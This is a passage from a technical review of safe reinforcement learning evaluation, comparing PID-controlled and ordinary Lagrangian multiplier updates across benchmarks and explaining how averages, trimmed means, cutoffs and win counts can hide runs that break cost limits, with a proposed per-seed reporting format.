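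The advantage did not last to the end of training. PID control met the limit in 79% of task and level combinations, compared with 96% for PPO-Lagrangian. PID control's final violations were small, and most were on the middle level, where it met the limit on only four of eight tasks.

The controller gains suggest a possible reason. In the same per-step units, PPO-Lagrangian's learning rate is 3 and PID control's integral gain is 0.01, so the PID controller's integral term acts 300 times more slowly than PPO-Lagrangian's update. Stooke and colleagues kept the integral term at the same strength and added proportional control, while CRAX mostly replaces integral control with proportional control.

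A proportional term is positive only while cost exceeds the limit. If the integral term is too weak to supply enough penalty alone, cost has to stay slightly above the limit to sustain the penalty. Stooke and colleagues note that the integral term is needed to remove such lasting violations. One result from the CRAX sweep fits this explanation. On Point Goal, cost ended 3.3 above the limit with K_P = 1, but only 0.1 above it with K_P = 10 or 30. On Point Push, however, K_P = 1 gave the lowest cost of the three, and each value had only three seeds.

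OmniSafe's benchmark provides another comparison of final policies, on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. For each rule, the table shows the number of tasks on which average cost met the limit and the number on which its return was higher.

| | PPO, ordinary update | PPO, PID control | TRPO, ordinary update | TRPO, PID control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within the limit | 8 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
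| Tasks with the higher return | 12 | 2 | 11 | 3 |

With PPO, PID control was no more likely to meet the limit and usually had a lower return. With TRPO, it met the limit on three more tasks, but usually at a lower return. Many of the differences are within the noise, but the pattern in return is consistent across both algorithms. This contrasts with the original experiments, in which proportional control gave a better tradeoff between return and violations. However, OmniSafe's results describe only the final policies, so they don't show how many violations occurred during training.

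Neither codebase includes a repeat of the original sweep of K_I with and without proportional control. CRAX's sweep of K_I comes closest, but it kept K_P at 10. Its K_I values of 0.001 to 0.1 are also on a different scale from those in the PID paper. On Point Goal, they equal 0.000001 to 0.0001 when applied to the episode total, while the useful range in the original experiments was about 0.0001 to 0.1. Even if the PID paper's controller received costs scaled by one tenth, the two ranges would overlap only between 0.00001 and 0.0001.

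## What summary scores show and hide

A hyperparameter sweep with many seeds and tasks and well-tuned baselines can still mislead if averaging hides the failed runs. This happens easily in safe reinforcement learning because each run yields both a return and a cost, and a good average for one can hide failures in the other.

### Tools for summarising returns

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed several tools for summarising results from a few runs on each of many tasks. All of them start by putting the scores on a common scale, which for video games usually sets a random player's score at 0 and an average human's at 1.

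The interquartile mean pools the runs from all tasks, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 3.0. The ordinary mean is 0.8, mostly because of the run that scored 3.0. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle four scores, is 0.6. The median, 0.55, also resists the outlier, but it ignores the size of almost every score and varies more from one experiment to the next. When Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, the median was still quite uncertain with 50 runs, and the interquartile mean had much narrower intervals.

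They calculate those intervals with a stratified bootstrap. For each task, a program randomly draws as many runs as the researchers have, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then recomputes the summary, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. On the Atari games, this worked well with ten runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow.

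A performance profile shows the whole distribution by plotting, for every score τ, the share of runs that score above τ. In the example, half the runs score above 0.55. The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on the same task, averaged over tasks. It does not measure the size of the improvement. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several published improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%.

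Even for return alone, the choice of summary score can change how algorithms rank. In tests on 55 Atari games, the ranking by median differed from the ranking by interquartile mean.

### Why costs need different treatment

Dropping extreme runs makes sense for returns, because one lucky run is weak evidence of typical performance. With costs, the extreme runs may be the dangerous ones. Suppose eight runs have costs of 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 60 and 90, and the limit is 25. The mean is 30.9, but the interquartile mean is 18.8, well under the limit. The two worst runs could have cost 600 and 900 without changing it. On a benchmark of eight tasks, a method could fail completely on two and have the same interquartile mean as one that narrowly failed on both. The constraint J_C ≤ d also applies to the mean cost, and a trimmed mean estimates a different quantity.

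Averaging return and cost separately can also hide failed runs. If one run has a return of 40 and a cost of 45, and another has zero return and zero cost, the averages are 20 and 22.5. Together they look like the results of a useful agent within the cost limit, although one run was unsafe and the other did nothing.

Less active driving may also explain part of the safety improvement that Tetteh and Fleming found on their hardest driving setting. With their method, 28.6% of episodes had no cost but a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. On their FormulaOne task, none of 1,000 evaluation episodes completed the first of seven stages, and the configurations with lower costs had mostly just travelled less far.

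Wagner and colleagues combine return and violations in a "safe reward", which replaces the return of any episode with a violation with zero and then averages over all episodes. This works when returns are positive. But on the harder version of Point Goal, PID control had an average return of −2.3 and a safe reward of −1.8, because violations improved its score by replacing negative returns with zero.

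The other tools need smaller changes. A bootstrap has to resample each run's return and cost together. A cost profile can plot the share of runs with cost at or below each threshold τ, and its value at τ = d is the share of runs within the limit. The probability of improvement needs a rule for deciding which of two runs is better. Safety Gym provides part of one by ranking every agent within the limit above every agent over it, but under that rule a tiny difference in cost can decide the comparison.

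### An average within the limit, and the runs behind it

A user normally deploys one trained policy, so what matters is whether that policy respects the limit. An average over ten seeds doesn't answer this. In the revised experiments by Spoor and colleagues, PID control had an average cost of 24.85 ± 8.39 on PointButton1, which satisfies the limit of 25. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the chance that a run exceeds the limit is

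1 − Φ((25 − 24.85) / 8.39) = 1 − Φ(0.018) ≈ 0.49,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. About half of the runs would therefore break the limit. The table applies the same calculation to all four navigation tasks.

| Task | Ordinary update: cost | Estimated runs over 25 | PID control: cost | Estimated runs over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 19.94 ± 7.73 | 26% | 23.37 ± 6.63 | 40% |
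| PointGoal1 | 25.52 ± 0.56 | 82% | 30.84 ± 1.98 | over 99% |
| PointButton1 | 26.73 ± 2.30 | 77% | 24.85 ± 8.39 | 49% |
| PointPush1 | 25.35 ± 2.37 | 56% | 20.36 ± 3.27 | 8% |

The estimate for PID control on PointButton1 hardly depends on assuming a normal distribution, because any symmetric distribution centred so close to the limit would put about half the runs above it. The other estimates are rougher. A caption in the supplement also suggests that the standard deviations may include variation within the last 5% of training as well as between seeds.

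The multiplier update steers each run towards the limit of 25 rather than safely under it. If the update works well, the runs end up scattered around the limit, with roughly half above, so a high share of runs just over it does not mean that the multiplier is malfunctioning.

Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether users should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. When they trained PID control on PointButton1 with a limit of 10, the average cost was 15.56 ± 4.34, which is over that limit. By the same normal estimate, though, only about 1.5% of those runs would exceed 25. Average return fell from 5.41 to 3.83, or by 29%, which gives a rough idea of how much return a stricter limit sacrifices. How much stricter the limit has to be depends on the spread between runs. For 95% of runs to stay below 25, the average cost would have to be about 11 with a standard deviation of 8.39,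 but could be as high as 24 with a standard deviation of 0.56.

An average can also be worse than most of its runs. One FormulaOne configuration tested by Tetteh and Fleming had an average cost of 30.5, above the limit of 25, although two of its three runs were within the limit.

### When a fraction of a unit decides the result

Tomilin and colleagues call a method safe on a task if its average cost over ten seeds is below 25. By this rule, PPO-Lagrangian is safe on seven of the eight easiest-level tasks (88%). It fails only on Point Circle, where its average cost is 25.3. Confidence intervals on that task are about ±5%, which is more than one unit at this cost, so the experiment can't distinguish 25.3 from 24.9.

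Wins can be recounted with other cutoffs using the published averages. The table covers all 24 combinations of task and level, and a method wins if it has the highest return among methods with cost below 25. CRPO uses no multiplier. It improves reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces cost when it is not.

| Method | Wins | Safe at a cutoff of 25 | Safe at 25.5 | Safe at 27 |
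|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| PID control | 1 | 19 | 21 | 24 |
| P3O | 8 | 17 | 18 | 21 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 | 18 | 21 |

With a cutoff of 27, PID control moves from third place to joint first. CRPO gains seven combinations and draws level with P3O.

The win counts are just as fragile. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest return, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was over the cutoff, so the win went to PPO-Lagrangian, with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Raising the cutoff to 25.5 would change the winner in three of the 24 combinations. CRPO would then have five wins instead of three, tying with FOCOPS.

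The limit has a similar effect in the study by Spoor and colleagues, who choose the best method on each task only from those that satisfy it. They name none on PointGoal1, where the limit is 25. PID control clearly exceeded the limit, but the best fixed multiplier had a cost of 25.48 and the ordinary update 25.52. With ten seeds, the 95% interval for the fixed multiplier runs from about 24.2 to 26.8, so its true average may well satisfy the limit. The interval for the ordinary update is about 25.1 to 25.9, so its excess is probably real, but it is only 2% of the limit. The fixed multiplier failed on this task and PID control passed on PointButton1, although their shares of unsafe runs were not very different. By the normal estimate, about 60% of the fixed multiplier's runs exceeded 25, compared with 49% of PID control's.

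A tolerance, such as 5% above the limit, would prevent some of these reversals, provided the authors set it before seeing the results. But it only moves the threshold, so readers still need the average cost and its interval.

### Measures that rank methods differently

P3O has the most wins in CRAX, and it learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight easiest-level tasks. Tomilin and colleagues also compared its excess cost during training with that of PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and FOCOPS. P3O had the most excess cost on every task where any of the four broke the limit, except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its excess averaged more than 25 over the whole of training, although its final cost was 19.3. P3O may therefore be a good choice for training in simulation but a poor one for training on a real robot.

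A count of wins also doesn't show their size. One of P3O's eight wins came on the hardest level of Spider Lift, with a return of 0.1. The other safe methods had even lower returns, while PPO without a limit reached 15.6. PPO has two wins, on tasks where it happened to stay below 25 with no limit imposed.

The normalised scores from Safety Gym divide a method's cost above the limit by the corresponding excess for PPO without a limit. This helps when tasks have very different cost scales, but it can make equal violations look very unequal. On the easiest level of CRAX, P3O's final cost on Point Circle and CRPO's on Humanoid Velocity were both 29.0, four units over the limit. PPO's costs on those tasks were 45 and 1,153. The normalised violations are

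4 / (45 − 25) = 20% and 4 / (1,153 − 25) ≈ 0.4%.

If PPO stays within the limit by itself, as it does on two of the easiest-level tasks, the ratio has no sensible meaning.

Violation rates measure how often a method goes over the limit, while average cost also depends on how far over it goes. On Swimmer Velocity, Wagner and colleagues report that 98% of episodes with SB-TRPO had no violation, compared with 90% for a method called CUP. But SB-TRPO's average cost was 0.87, and CUP's was 0.14. The cost of an unsafe episode must therefore have averaged around 40 for SB-TRPO and about 1.4 for CUP. Which method is safer depends on whether one long violation is worse than many brief ones.

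Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects with an identity:

average excess = share of episodes over the limit × average excess in those episodes.

One study tested agents that adapt to a new task from recent experience without changing their network weights. The baseline, Safe AD, learns by imitating recorded learning histories. The study's version, A-Lag, adds a multiplier that rises after an episode exceeds its cost budget. With a simulated ant, A-Lag exceeded the budget in 18% of episodes and Safe AD in 36%, but A-Lag's violations were about twice as large (12 units compared with 6), so the average excess across all episodes was about 2.2 for both. With a simulated cheetah, A-Lag had a slightly lower average cost and a lower average excess but exceeded the budget more often.

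### What recent papers disclose

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much of this a reader can check. They are too few to represent the field.

| Study | Seeds | Spread | Results for each seed | What its safety percentages count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoor and colleagues | 10 | Standard deviations | None in the results tables | None given |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 10, or 3 in sweeps | 95% intervals in plots, none in the tables of final results | None in the results tables | Tasks |
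| Wagner and colleagues | 5 | Standard deviations | None in the results tables | Episodes |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 3 to 10 | Intervals from resampling seeds | For some comparisons | Episodes, with a count of runs on one task |
| Kwon and colleagues | 3 | Standard errors in plots | Differences between methods | Episodes |

"88% safe" can mean 88% of tasks in one paper and 88% of episodes in another. Only Tetteh and Fleming also count the runs that exceed the limit, and they do so for one comparison with three seeds.

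Readers need to know what a reported spread measures. Wagner and colleagues describe their ± values as variability across five seeds, but some are too large for that. CPO, an older constrained method, has a cost of 0.98 ± 6.63 on Car Circle. Costs can't be negative, and five non-negative values averaging 0.98 can't have a standard deviation above 2.2. For another method, the ± value on one task is exactly ten times the average. That ratio would result from 100 measurements, such as 20 from each of five seeds, if all but one were zero. The ± values probably mix variation between seeds with variation over time, so readers can't use them to estimate how many runs were safe.

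Averages can hide large differences between seeds, as the results in the paper by Kwon and colleagues show. On a navigation task, A-Lag's average cost was 0.35 lower than Safe AD's, but the differences for the three seeds were −0.12, −1.79 and +0.87. Most of the improvement came from one seed, and A-Lag's cost was higher on another. With the ant, adding the adaptive multiplier to the same agent raised the average cost, and again most of the change came from one seed. Because these are differences between two methods, readers still can't count how many runs of either method stayed within budget.

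### A format for a robustness claim

A paper that claims robustness could plot return against cost for every setting on every task, with one point per seed and a line at the cost limit. A table could then give each setting's average return and cost, the number of runs within the limit, and an uncertainty interval for the share of runs within it. The invented results below are for one task with a cost limit of 25 and ten seeds per setting.

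| Gain | Average return | Cost of each run | Average cost | Runs within the limit | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 | 21, 22, 22, 23, 23, 24, 24, 24, 26, 31 | 24 | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 1 | 30 | 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 26, 28, 31, 34, 39 | 24 | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 10 | 14 | 23, 23, 24, 24, 24, 24, 24, 24, 25, 25 | 24 | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |

Average cost is 24 at every gain, so a plot of it would be flat. But half the runs exceed the cost limit at a gain of 1, and return at a gain of 10 is less than half the return at a gain of 1. With the costs of individual runs, readers can also apply a different limit or tolerance.

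The intervals are exact binomial intervals, which treat each run as a pass or a fail. A bootstrap would not work for the last row. Every resample of ten safe runs is also all safe, so the interval would be 100% to 100%.

The claim could then state the range of gains, the tasks, the lowest share of runs within the limit at any gain, and the largest loss of return compared with the best gain. Pooling the rows estimates how a gain picked at random from the three would do. Of the 30 runs, 23 (77%) are within the limit, with an interval from about 58% to 90%. The pooled figure should not replace the separate rows, because it would hide the poor result at a gain of 1.

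Publishing every run, as Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, takes very little extra work once training is finished, but narrowing the intervals requires many more runs. With three seeds per setting, as in the CRAX sweeps, three safe runs out of three give an interval of 29% to 100% for the share of safe runs. Ruling out a share below 90% at a single setting requires at least 36 runs, all of them safe.
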